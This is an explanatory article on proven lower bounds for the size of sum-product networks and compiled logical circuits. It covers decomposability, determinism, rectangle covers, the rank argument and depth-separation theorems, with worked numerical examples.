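# Lower bounds on the size of sum-product networks and compiled circuits

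## What is a sum-product network, and why does its size matter?

A sum-product network is a graph that represents a probability distribution and whose nodes add and multiply numbers. Poon and Domingos named the model in *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), a paper they first presented in 2011. A computer can use the network to calculate the exact probability of any partial observation in time proportional to the size of the graph. But for certain distributions, computer scientists have proved that the number of nodes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, whatever method is used to build the network. These proofs also matter for the hope that people could understand such a model by reading its sums and products, since a graph with 10³⁰ nodes is too large to read or store.

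Suppose 30 yes/no variables describe a patient's symptoms and illnesses. They allow 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion, and a full probability table needs a row for each. If a doctor observes five of the variables, the probability of that observation, called a marginal probability, is the sum of the roughly 34 million rows that agree with the five values. A Bayesian network is more compact because it records only how each variable depends on a few others, but this does not in general make the sum easier. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) notes that computing marginals is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which nobody knows how to do fast. Sum-product networks restrict the form of their graph so that the sum is always easy relative to the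 network's size, but a difficult distribution then needs a large network.

### Nodes and scopes

An *input node* holds a simple distribution over a single variable. For example, an input for rain with probability 0.9 returns 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it does not. An input may also be an *indicator*, which returns 1 for one value of its variable and 0 for the other. A *product node* multiplies the values of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A *sum node* multiplies each child's value by a weight and adds the results. The calculation runs from the inputs up to the final node, the root, whose value is the probability. A node may have several parents, so the network can compute a value once and reuse it, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. Any graph of this kind is a *probabilistic circuit*. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial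 Intelligence (Part I)*, credits the name to researchers at UCLA who wanted one name for several older models that worked the same way.

Marginals are easy to compute in a circuit that meets two further conditions, but not in circuits generally. Both conditions concern a node's *scope*, the set of variables on which its value depends. A circuit is *decomposable* if the children of every product node have disjoint scopes. It is *smooth* (older papers say "complete") if the children of every sum node have the same scope. A sum-product network is a probabilistic circuit that is decomposable and smooth and has no negative weights.

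### A network over three variables

The network below describes whether it rains, whether the road is wet and whether the bus is late, using six inputs, four products and three sums. The last two columns show a single calculation from the inputs to the root.

| Node | What it computes | Rain, wet road, late bus | Rain, late bus, road unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | input: rain with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
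| R₂ | input: rain with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| W₁ | input: wet with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| W₂ | input: wet with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| L₁ | input: late with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L₂ | input: late with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A₁ | W₁ × L₁ | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| A₂ | W₂ × L₂ | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| M₁ | 0.75 A₁ + 0.25 A₂ | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| M₂ | 0.25 A₁ + 0.75 A₂ | 0.15 | 0.3 |
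| B₁ | R₁ × M₁ | 0.333 | 0.45 |
| B₂ | R₂ × M₂ | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Root | 0.4 B₁ + 0.6 B₂ | **0.1512** | **0.216** |

So the probability of rain, a wet road and a late bus together is 0.1512. To get the marginal probability of rain and a late bus, whatever the state of the road, we set both road inputs to 1 and leave the others unchanged. The same pass gives 0.216. As a check, computing the dry-road case separately gives 0.0648, and 0.1512 + 0.0648 = 0.216. Dividing 0.1512 by 0.216 gives 0.7, the probability that the road is wet given rain and a late bus.

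The trick works because the addition can be moved from the root down to the inputs. The marginal is the root's value for a wet road plus its value for a dry one. At a sum node, the total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the totals, so the addition can be done at the children instead. At the product node B₁, the road affects M₁ but not R₁, so the total is R₁ times the total of M₁. Decomposability guarantees that every product node behaves like this, so the addition can continue down to the inputs, where 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If a product node instead multiplied R₁ by R₂, two inputs about the same variable, the correct total over rain and no rain would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but setting both inputs to 1 would give 1.

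Smoothness prevents a different mistake. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) gives a circuit over A and B with two terms. One equals 1 when A and B are both true, and the other equals 1 when A is false and does not include B. Two assignments make A false, each with value 1, so the total for "A false" should be 2 (the values are not yet scaled to add up to 1). The pass returns 1 because the term without B is counted once instead of twice. Multiplying that term by "B or not B" fixes the error, and such repairs increase the size of any circuit only modestly. Decomposability has no repair that adds so little to the size.

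One pass through a sum-product network computes the probability of any partial observation, using roughly one arithmetic step for each edge of the graph. This network has 14 edges. Each yes/no variable can be true, false or unobserved, so three variables allow 27 partial observations and 100 variables allow 3¹⁰⁰. Because a single network handles all of them, it is less surprising that some distributions need a very large one.

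### Determinism, and where these circuits came from

A sum node is *deterministic* if, for any full assignment of values to the variables, at most one of its children is non-zero. The root of the network above is not deterministic, because both its children are positive when it rains, the road is wet and the bus is late. Suppose we replace R₁ and R₂ with indicators of rain and no rain, and W₁ and W₂ with indicators of a wet and a dry road. Every sum node then has at most one non-zero child, and the circuit becomes a small Bayesian network in which it rains with probability 0.4. The road is wet with probability 0.75 after rain and 0.25 otherwise, and the bus is late with probability 0.6 on a wet road and 0.2 on a dry one.

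Determinism makes it easy to find the most probable assignment. We can replace every sum with a maximum, keep the weights, and evaluate the circuit in one pass. The best values are then 0.6 for A₁ and 0.8 for A₂, 0.45 for M₁ and 0.6 for M₂, and 0.36 at the root, which is the probability of no rain, a dry road and a punctual bus. This works because a sum with only one non-zero term equals its largest term. Without determinism, the method can fail. For example, a sum node might have weight 0.4 on "rain" and weight 0.3 on each of two other children that both mean "no rain". The maximum picks rain at 0.4, although no rain has probability 0.6. Choi and Darwiche prove that for circuits that are only decomposable and smooth, deciding whether any assignment has a value above a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. They also point out that Poon and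 Domingos had used the maximum method on non-deterministic networks, where it is not correct.

The slip has a history, since the earliest of these circuits were all deterministic. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, built them by translating, or *compiling*, Bayesian networks. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, first published in 2000, starts from a table for two variables A and B with entries 0.03, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.14. He multiplies each entry by indicators for the values in its row and adds the results into one polynomial. Setting indicators to 1 or 0 selects the rows to add, so the probability that A is true is 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. The full polynomial has exponentially many terms, but factoring it using the Bayesian network's structure can make it far shorter, depending on how complex the dependencies are. Lowd and Domingos (2012),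 in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits*, first published in 2008, learned such circuits directly from data. Poon and Domingos then dropped determinism and treated the circuits as models in their own right. They showed that sum-product networks can represent essentially all tractable graphical models, which encouraged speculation that they might cover every distribution with easy marginals.

### More restrictions, and two measures

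Some tasks need more than marginals. Imposing a logical constraint on a model, for example, can involve multiplying two distributions. To do this efficiently, the two circuits should divide the variables in the same way. A *variable tree* specifies this division. It is a binary tree whose leaves are the variables, and each branching splits a set of variables in two. A circuit is *structured-decomposable* if every product node splits its scope according to the same variable tree. The bus network qualifies, since B₁ and B₂ both separate rain from the other two variables, and A₁ and A₂ both separate road from bus. Adding a product node that separates rain and road from bus would leave the network decomposable but not structured-decomposable. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes efficient multiplication as the main advantage of the restriction.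 Multiplying circuits with different structures is #P-hard in general.

A circuit is *monotone* if it has no negative weights or constants. Sum-product networks are monotone by definition, but a circuit can have negative weights and still never return a negative probability.

*Size* here means the number of nodes, which is 13 in the bus network. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, count edges instead. The choice hardly matters for the theorems, because a graph with *s* nodes has fewer than *s*² edges, so an exponential lower bound on one count implies an exponential lower bound on the other. *Depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the root, and *product depth* is the largest number of product nodes on any such path. The bus network has depth 4 and product depth 2.

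### The logical counterparts

Many of the size bounds began as results about logic. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis 2011, first published in 2002) compares more than a dozen ways of writing a logical formula as a graph of AND and OR gates, with negation only at the inputs. If the children of every AND gate share no variables, the graph is a *DNNF*, short for decomposable negation normal form. If, in addition, no two children of an OR gate can be true together, it is a *d-DNNF*, or deterministic DNNF. The second condition makes it easy to count the assignments that satisfy the formula, since the counts for the children of an OR gate add up. Darwiche and Marquis remark that a language for compiled formulas need not be easy for people to write or interpret, because its purpose is to give fast answers.

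Replacing every sum with an OR, every product with an AND, and every input with the condition under which it is non-zero turns a sum-product network into a logical circuit, once the edges with weight zero are dropped. The circuit is true for exactly the assignments to which the network gives a positive value. These assignments are the network's *support*. The conversion works because a sum of non-negative numbers is positive when at least one of them is, and a product is positive when all of them are. It can fail with negative weights, because two non-zero terms could cancel.

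If rain always wets the road in the deterministic bus network, M₁ gives weight 1 to A₁ and weight 0 to A₂. The inputs for the bus are never zero, so they drop out, and the logical circuit is "rain and wet, or no rain and (wet or dry)". All eight assignments satisfy it except the two that combine rain with a dry road.

This translation does not enlarge the graph, and *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) shows that it preserves decomposability, smoothness and determinism. Suppose someone proves that every DNNF for a certain formula has at least a million nodes. Every sum-product network with that formula as its support must then have at least a million nodes too, whatever its weights, because a smaller one would translate into a smaller DNNF. The argument gives no bound for a distribution that assigns every assignment a positive probability,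 however small, because the support is then the formula that is always true.

### Size, not possibility

A circuit that meets all of these restrictions can still represent any distribution over a finite set of yes/no variables. To do so, one sum node has a child for every possible assignment, weighted by that assignment's probability. Each child is a product of *n* indicators, one per variable, and equals 1 for its own assignment and 0 for all the others. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, liken this kind of construction to a giant lookup table. It is decomposable because each product mentions each variable once, smooth because every product mentions all the variables, and deterministic because only one product is ever non-zero. It is also monotone, and it can follow any variable tree if the indicators are multiplied in the right order,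 but it has up to 2ⁿ terms.

For three variables, such a table has only eight rows and holds fewer numbers than the bus network. The comparison changes as the number of variables grows. Extending the bus network into a longer chain takes two inputs, two products and two sums for each new variable, so a chain over *n* variables has 6*n* − 5 nodes.

| Variables (*n*) | Chain network, 6*n* − 5 | *n*³ | Lookup table, 2ⁿ |
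|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 295 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 595 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Growth is *polynomial* when some fixed power of *n* bounds it, as in the two middle columns, and *exponential* when *n* is in the exponent. A pass takes time proportional to size, so if the size grows exponentially, the running time does too. At a billion terms a second, a pass over the lookup table takes about a millisecond for 20 variables, 13 days for 50, and some 40 trillion years for 100.

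Even when every class of circuits can represent every function, the classes can differ in *expressive efficiency*, or succinctness, which is how small a circuit in the class can be for a given function. One class is at least as succinct as another if, for every circuit in the other, it contains an equivalent circuit that is at most polynomially larger. Darwiche and Marquis stress that the definition requires only that this circuit exist, though it may be hard to find.

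An *exponential separation* is a family of functions, one for each *n*, that has polynomial-size circuits in one class but only exponential-size circuits in another. A single function cannot show this because its smallest circuit has a fixed size. Poon and Domingos give the example of the uniform distribution over strings of *n* bits with an even number of 1s. A sum-product network can process the bits in order with two nodes at each position, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number, so its size grows in proportion to *n*. A flat mixture has a single sum node over products of one-variable inputs. If one of those products left any bit uncertain, it would give positive probability to a string with an odd number of 1s, which must have probability zero. Each product can therefore cover only one string, so the mixture needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ products, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

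Theorems usually state such bounds as 2^Ω(*n*), which means at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough. The constant can matter a good deal in practice. At 100 variables, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ nodes if *c* = 1, which is far too many to build, but only four nodes if *c* = 1/50. With the smaller constant, the bound reaches 2¹⁰⁰ only at 5,000 variables.

Size also limits learning. Leland and Choi observe that if no small network of some class comes close to a distribution, then no algorithm that searches within that class can learn the distribution accurately. Poon and Domingos accepted from the start that many distributions have no polynomial-size sum-product network. They called it an empirical question whether polynomial-size networks are enough for real problems.

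## How can anyone prove that no small circuit exists?

Drawing a small circuit for a function proves that one exists. Proving that none exists is harder, because the proof must rule out every circuit below a certain size, including designs nobody has thought of.

Counting shows that most logical functions have no small circuit. A function of 20 yes/no variables gives true or false for each of 1,048,576 assignments, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A circuit with two inputs to each gate is determined by whether each gate is an AND or an OR and which two nodes feed it. For 10,000 gates, these choices allow at most about 2^276,000 circuits, so all but a minute fraction of the functions need more than 10,000 gates. But counting does not identify any of them. To prove that a particular function is hard, we need a property that every function with a small circuit has and that this function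 lacks.

In *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2016) showed that if a function has a small DNNF (a decomposable logical circuit), then a small number of rectangles covers all the assignments that make the function true. A *rectangle* is the set of assignments we get by splitting the variables into two parts, choosing a set of settings for each part, and combining every setting from one set with every setting from the other. For example, the assignments to rain, road and bus in which it rains form a rectangle, because the other two variables can take any values. The two-bit assignments 00 and 11 do not form a rectangle if each bit is in its own part, because combining their settings freely would also produce 01 and 10.

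### From gates to rectangles

Take a circuit over four bits that is true when bit 1 equals bit 3 and bit 2 equals bit 4:

((x₁ AND x₃) OR (¬x₁ AND ¬x₃)) AND ((x₂ AND x₄) OR (¬x₂ AND ¬x₄))

Each satisfying assignment has a *certificate*, a piece of the circuit that is enough to show that the output is true. A certificate starts at the output and extends downwards, including both children of each AND gate it reaches, since both have to be true, and just one true child of each OR gate. For the assignment 1111, the certificate contains the output, both OR gates, the gates "x₁ AND x₃" and "x₂ AND x₄", and the four inputs below them.

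In a decomposable circuit, every certificate is a tree in which no variable occurs twice. A certificate branches only at AND gates, and the two subcircuits below a decomposable AND gate share no variables, so the branches never meet again lower down.

This lets us recombine certificates. If the certificates of two assignments both contain some gate *g*, replacing the part below *g* in one with the part below *g* in the other gives another certificate, because nothing below *g* shares a variable with anything outside it. In the example, the certificates of 1111 and 0000 both contain the OR gate that compares bits 1 and 3. If we keep 1111's branch below that gate and 0000's branches everywhere else, we get a certificate for 1010, which does satisfy the function. The same exchange works for any two assignments whose certificates contain *g*, so these assignments form a rectangle, with the variables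 below *g* as one part and all the other variables as the other part.

Every satisfying assignment passes through some gate, so the rectangles of all the gates cover the function. The output gate has every variable below it and none outside, so its rectangle is the whole function, and a cover that includes it gives no useful lower bound. The cover has to consist of *balanced* rectangles, in which each part holds at least a third of the variables.

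Bova and colleagues find the rectangles by walking down from the output, always to the child with more variables below it. The walk stops at the first gate with at most two thirds of all the variables. That gate has at least a third of them, because each gate has two children and the larger child has at least half of its parent's variables. With 30 variables, for example, the walk goes from a gate with at least 21 variables to one with at least 11. They record that gate's rectangle, replace the gate with the constant "false", and simplify. An AND gate with a false child becomes false, and an OR gate loses the child. The result is a smaller decomposable circuit, which can have lost only assignments in the recorded rectangle. Then they start again from the output. Once the remaining circuit uses fewer than two thirds of the variables, it counts as one last rectangle, since the unused variables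 can take any value and can be added to the smaller part.

Each round removes at least one gate, so a circuit with *s* gates yields at most *s* balanced rectangles. If every balanced cover of a function needs at least a million rectangles, then every DNNF for that function has at least a million gates, and so does every sum-product network that has the function as its support. Bova and colleagues count gates in circuits where each gate has two inputs. Converting a circuit with unlimited inputs per gate to this form can square its size, so a lower bound of 2¹⁰⁰ for two-input circuits becomes 2⁵⁰ for circuits with unlimited inputs.

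If the circuit is also deterministic, the rectangles are disjoint. In a DNNF, an assignment may have several certificates, so it can still satisfy the circuit after one gate is removed and appear again in a later rectangle. In a d-DNNF, each satisfying assignment has exactly one certificate, so removing a gate removes all the assignments in its rectangle and no others. A function that needs many disjoint rectangles therefore needs a large d-DNNF, even if a few overlapping rectangles would cover it.

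### Alice and Bob

Researchers in *communication complexity* had long counted rectangles for a different purpose. In their standard problem, Alice knows the values of some of the variables, Bob knows the rest, and they want to find out whether a function is true while exchanging as few bits as possible. *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2018) describes a version in which Alice guesses a single message to send and Bob checks it using his own variables. If 1,024 rectangles cover the function, Alice can send the number of a rectangle that fits her values, which takes 10 bits. Conversely, the inputs on which a given message convinces Bob always form a rectangle. Since 9 bits are enough to number 512 rectangles, a proof that Alice must send at least 10 bits is also a proof that the cover has more than 512 rectangles.

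In this game, Alice and Bob each see a fixed set of variables, whereas a circuit may split the variables differently at every gate, so each rectangle in its cover can have its own partition. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016) traces such covers to work on branching programs, an older kind of decision diagram, that do not read their variables in a fixed order. Bova and colleagues could therefore reuse bounds that others had already proved. Jukna and Schnitger had studied a function that is true for graphs on *n* vertices that avoid certain triangles. A formula of size proportional to *n*² expresses it, but every balanced cover needs 2^Ω(*n*²) rectangles, and hence every DNNF needs that many gates. The function has one variable for each possible edge, about *n*²/2 in all, so the bound is exponential in the number of variables. Earlier methods had mostly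 given weaker bounds or needed a long argument specific to each function.

### The same argument with weights

The logical circuit records only which assignments are possible. Martens and Medabalimi had already proved a version for the network itself, weights included. If a sum-product network has *s* nodes, its output equals a sum

*g*₁*h*₁ + *g*₂*h*₂ + … + *g*ₖ*h*ₖ, with *k* ≤ *s*²,

in which all the functions are non-negative, and in each term *g* and *h* depend on the two parts of a balanced partition. Different terms may use different partitions.

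The proof works the same way. We walk down to a node whose scope has a suitable size, set the node's value to 0, and see how much the output drops. The drop equals the node's value times a non-negative function of the variables outside its scope, because no product above the node multiplies its value by anything that depends on the variables in its scope. We repeat this until the output is 0 everywhere, so the drops add up to the original output.

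The bus network from the previous section takes two rounds. The first walk goes from the root through B₁ to M₁, whose scope is the road and the bus. For the input with rain, a wet road and a late bus, setting M₁ to 0 lowers the root by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.1332. The next walk ends at M₂, and setting it to 0 removes the remaining 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.018. The two terms sum to 0.1512, the value of the root. So this 13-node network is a sum of two products, each separating rain from the other two variables, while the theorem's upper bound is 169 products.

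The square in *s*² comes from replacing each product node that has many children with a tree of two-child products. *Continuous Noisy-Loop Models* (2026) assumes two-child products and gets at most *s* terms, for continuous as well as binary variables. It also balances the partitions over any chosen block of variables, by counting only the variables in that block on the walk down from the root.

Because the terms are non-negative, none can exceed the total, so wherever the network outputs 0, every term is 0 as well. The assignments where a single term is positive therefore form a balanced rectangle inside the support. Martens and Medabalimi use this to prove a lower bound on the size of networks that represent the uniform distribution over spanning trees. The argument would fail with negative weights, because two terms could cancel.

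### The equality function

The number of rectangles a function needs can depend heavily on the partition. An example is the *equality function*, which is true when the first half of an *n*-bit string equals the second half, and which Martens and Medabalimi use to compare networks of different depths. The four-bit circuit above computes it for *n* = 4. We can write the function as a matrix, with a row for each setting of the first half and a column for each setting of the second:

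| Bits 1 and 2 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **01** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The columns give bits 3 and 4.)

Suppose the partition splits the variables into the first half and the second half. A rectangle then selects some rows and some columns and includes every cell where they cross. If it contained two of the 1s, say 00|00 and 11|11, it would also contain 00|11, where the function is false. So each rectangle inside the function contains a single 1, and a cover needs 2^(*n*/2) rectangles, which is 1,024 for *n* = 20.

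The weighted version uses the *rank* of the matrix, the largest number of linearly independent rows. In the matrix of a single product *g* × *h*, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the rank is at most 1. The matrix of a sum of *k* such products therefore has rank at most *k*. The equality matrix for 20 bits is the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, which has rank 1,024, so no sum of fewer than 1,024 products across this partition can equal it. This holds even if the products can be negative.

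Rank also gives a lower bound on the number of disjoint rectangles needed to cover a function, and Bova and colleagues use it this way. The bound can fail when the rectangles overlap. For example, the function that is true when bits 1 and 3 are both 1, or bits 2 and 4 are both 1, can be covered by two overlapping rectangles that split the bits into halves {1, 2} and {3, 4}. With that split its matrix has rank 3, so a disjoint cover needs at least three rectangles. For some other functions, the gap between overlapping and disjoint covers is exponential whatever partitions the rectangles use. Bova and colleagues prove this with a function due to Sauerhoff.

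A partition can also keep matching bits in the same part, for example with bits 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 in one part, and bits 6 to 10 and 16 to 20 in the other. The function is true exactly when all five pairs in each part match. The conditions on the two parts share no variables, so the 1,024 satisfying assignments form a single rectangle. If a partition separates the two bits of *k* pairs and keeps the other pairs together, it needs 2ᵏ rectangles.

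Martens and Medabalimi give a circuit that uses this freedom. It compares each pair separately, with two products and a sum, and multiplies the results. With indicators as inputs, it has 3.5*n* + 1 nodes, or 71 for 20 bits. The lower bound of 1,024 applies only to circuits that have to separate the two halves, such as a structured-decomposable circuit whose variable tree splits them at the top. A bound for circuits in general has to hold for every balanced partition and allow a cover to mix partitions.

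### A bound that holds for every partition

One way to get such a bound is to show that every balanced rectangle inside the function, however it splits the variables, contains at most 1/*N* of the satisfying assignments. Any cover then needs at least *N* rectangles.

de Haan (2018), in *Expressing Linear Orders Requires Exponential-Size DNNFs*, does this for rankings of *n* candidates. There is one variable for each pair of candidates, which records who ranks above whom. An assignment satisfies the function if the pairwise results fit together into a single ranking, so there are *n*! satisfying assignments. If Ann beats Ben, Ben beats Cat and Cat beats Ann, the assignment fails.

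A balanced partition divides the pairs of candidates into two groups, red and green, each with at least a third of all pairs. de Haan shows that at least *n*/400 disjoint trios of candidates then contain pairs of both colours. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are such a trio, with Ann–Cat red and the other two pairs green. If a red setting in the rectangle puts Ann above Cat, then no green setting in the rectangle can put Cat above Ben and Ben above Ann, because otherwise the rectangle would also contain the combination of the two, which is a cycle and not a ranking. So the order Cat, Ben, Ann occurs nowhere in the rectangle. If the red setting puts Cat above Ann, the missing order is Ann, Ben, Cat.

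Each trio thus loses at least one of its six possible orders, which leaves at most 5/6 of them. The trios do not overlap, so these fractions multiply, and a rectangle contains at most a fraction (5/6)^(*n*/400) of all rankings. After generous rounding, de Haan concludes that a DNNF needs at least 2^(*n*/5200) gates. Because the constant in the exponent is tiny, this bound is only two gates for 5,200 candidates and reaches 2¹⁰⁰ at 520,000. He also constructs a DNNF of size 2^O(*n*), with gates for each set of candidates already ranked. For 20 candidates, it has about 11.5 million gates, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

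Earlier results implied that the size had to grow faster than any polynomial, but they assumed P ≠ NP. De Haan's proof does not need that assumption.

### Why this does not work for circuits in general

The exchange of subtrees fails when a variable can occur on both sides of an AND gate. In the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (¬x₁ OR x₃), for example, the assignments 101 and 010 both satisfy the formula and make the gate "x₁ OR x₂" true. But combining bits 1 and 2 of 101 with bit 3 of 010 gives 100, which makes the formula false. Because bit 1 affects both sides, the certificates can't be split into independent parts at the gate, and the assignments that pass through it need not form a rectangle.

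For general Boolean circuits, researchers have mostly relied on *gate elimination*. They fix one input, show that a few gates become redundant, and repeat for the remaining inputs. If fixing each of the *n* inputs removes at least three gates, the circuit has at least 3*n* gates. Because each step removes only a few gates, the bound stays proportional to *n*. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) lists the 3.1*n* bound that Li and Yang proved in 2021 as the best known in April 2026, more than fifty years after the method first appeared. Mishra and Santhanam then raised it to 3.5*n*, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). Yet the counting argument shows that almost every function needs exponentially many gates.

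The first bound that grows faster than *n* came on 24 November 2026. It is *n* times a power of log *n*, and it applies to checking that all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved it on the way to a theorem about matrix multiplication, and that two outside mathematicians noticed what it implied. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's setting to ordinary Boolean circuits.

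Unrestricted circuits that add and multiply numbers have a stronger bound, also from that week. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products over the entries of a matrix. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) for an *n* × *n* matrix, which is less than exponential. P versus NP, the best-known question about general circuits and algorithms, is still open.

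Gate elimination shows that each variable accounts for a few gates, which gives a lower bound of only a small multiple of *n* for *n* variables. The rectangle method gives much stronger bounds for decomposable circuits because each gate can account for only an exponentially small share of the satisfying assignments, so covering them all takes exponentially many gates.

Decomposable circuits also avoid a known obstacle to proving lower bounds for general circuits. In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich showed that a style of proof they called *natural proofs* is unlikely to work for general circuits. A natural proof uses an easily tested property that most functions have and that functions with small circuits lack. For general circuits, such a property would provide an efficient way to tell functions that only look random from truly random ones, and much of cryptography assumes that this is impossible.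 Aaronson thinks the new proofs about the permanent get round the obstacle because they use diagonalisation, an older technique. The rectangle method looks much like a natural proof, because a function with a DNNF of *s* gates contains a balanced rectangle with at least 1/*s* of its satisfying assignments, and a random function almost never contains one of that size unless *s* is exponential. But the obstacle arises only for circuits that can compute functions that look random, and small decomposable circuits cannot, because the large rectangle distinguishes their functions from random ones. Martens and Medabalimi similarly attribute their own strong results to the restrictions on sum-product networks, which make the networks both easy to compute with and easier to prove things about.

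## How much smaller can a deep circuit be than a shallow one?

A deep circuit can leave an expression in factored form, but a circuit that can only sum products of its inputs has to multiply it out. The expression (*a*₁ + *b*₁)(*a*₂ + *b*₂)…(*a*₂₀ + *b*₂₀) takes 20 sums and one product in factored form, but multiplying it out gives 2²⁰ terms, a little over a million. The theorems below show how much each extra layer can reduce a circuit's size, and at what depth the large reductions stop.

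### A single layer of products

Delalleau and Bengio, in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (2011), constructed a family of functions, which they call F, with *n* = 4^*i* inputs. The first layer multiplies the inputs in pairs, the second adds those products in pairs, the third multiplies the sums in pairs, and so on until one node remains. With 16 inputs and all weights equal to 1, the function is

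(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)(x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₉x₁₀ + x₁₁x₁₂)(x₁₃x₁₄ + x₁₅x₁₆).

Each node combines two others, so the deep circuit has *n* − 1 nodes above its inputs. A shallow circuit, with only one layer between the inputs and the output, needs at least 2^(√*n* − 1) nodes in that layer.

| Inputs (*n*) | Layers in the deep circuit | Nodes in the deep circuit | Nodes a shallow circuit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
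| 16 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 63 | 128 |
| 256 | 8 | 255 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 2,147,483,648 |

The proof counts monomials, the separate products that appear when we multiply a function out. An input is one monomial. A sum node in F doubles the count, because its two children have no monomials in common. A product node squares it, because each monomial from one child combines with each monomial from the other. With 256 inputs, the counts from the input layer to the root are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 64, 128, 16,384 and 32,768. No monomials cancel, because all the weights are positive.

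A shallow circuit has to compute F as a sum of plain products, each of which gives one of these monomials. Its output cannot be a product, because no monomial in F mixes variables from the first and second halves of the inputs. Its middle layer cannot contain a sum, because the output would then include a variable standing alone, and every monomial in F multiplies at least two variables.

This proof assumes the inputs are arbitrary real numbers. Delalleau and Bengio noted that it does not extend directly to yes/no variables, where two different polynomials, such as *x* and *x*², can agree on every input. The circuits for F are not smooth either. Yin and Zhao (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, make them smooth by adding to each product the condition that all the variables of its neighbour under the same sum are 0. For four variables this gives one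 term for the string 1100 and one for 0011. In general, the result is a uniform distribution over 2^(√*n* − 1) strings, each with exactly √*n* 1s. As with the strings that have an even number of 1s, changing one bit of any string in the set gives a string outside it, so a flat mixture needs a separate product for every string. For 256 variables, the flat mixture needs 32,768 products, while the deep network has 1,535 nodes, including inputs.

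In a second family, G, each node takes as input all but one of the nodes in the previous layer. With 10 inputs and five pairs of layers, the deep circuit has 101 nodes, while a shallow one needs at least 9⁵ = 59,049 nodes. But the products in G multiply sums that share variables, so these circuits are not decomposable and cannot compute marginals in one pass.

Martens and Medabalimi found a larger gap between circuits that differ by only one layer. By the rank argument in the previous section, a depth-two network for the equality function needs at least 2^(*n*/2) products, while a depth-three circuit that compares the bits pair by pair has only 3.5*n* + 1 nodes. For 100 bits, the shallow network needs at least about 10¹⁵ products and the deeper circuit has 351 nodes. An exponential gap remains even if the shallow network only has to approximate the function. Martens and Medabalimi count the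 input layer as part of the depth, so they call depths two and three here depths three and four.

### One more level of products

Martens and Medabalimi prove a *depth hierarchy*, in which one more product layer can make a network much smaller. The results above do not show this. For every product depth *d*, there is a function that a network of product depth *d* + 1 computes with O(*n*²) nodes, while every network of product depth *d* needs *n*^Ω((log *n*)^(1/2*d*)) nodes to compute it.

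The lower bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, but it is far from exponential. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the exponent for *d* = 2 is the fourth root of log *n*, which reaches 2 at 65,536 variables and 4 at 2²⁵⁶ variables. Since the deeper network may need *n*² nodes, the theorem would show no gap below 65,536 variables.

They adapted the result from work by Raz and Yehudayoff on *multilinear* circuits, in which no variable appears to a power above one. The adaptation relies on two facts. Any function of a yes/no variable can be written as *ax* + *b*, so a small subcircuit can replace each input of a network. Also, two multilinear polynomials that agree on all strings of 0s and 1s are identical, which removes the difficulty that Delalleau and Bengio raised.

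*A Near-Optimal Depth-Hierarchy Theorem for Small-Depth Multilinear Circuits* (Chillara, Engels and colleagues, 2018) explains why these particular functions cannot give a larger gap. At product depth *d*, the smallest circuits for them have about exp(*n*^(1/*d*)) nodes. The deeper circuit is therefore small only if the function has few variables, roughly (log *n*)^(*d*+1), and with so few variables the shallower circuit is not very large either.

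Chillara and colleagues therefore chose another function. They label each edge of a directed graph with a variable, multiply the labels along every path from a start point to an end point, and add the products. Joining two graphs side by side adds their functions and joining them end to end multiplies them, so the number of end-to-end joins controls the product depth. A circuit of product depth *d* + 1 can compute the function with O(*n*) nodes, but one of product depth *d* needs exp(*n*^Ω(1/*d*)) nodes, even if it may use negative weights. For any fixed *d*, this lower bound is exponential in a power of *n*.

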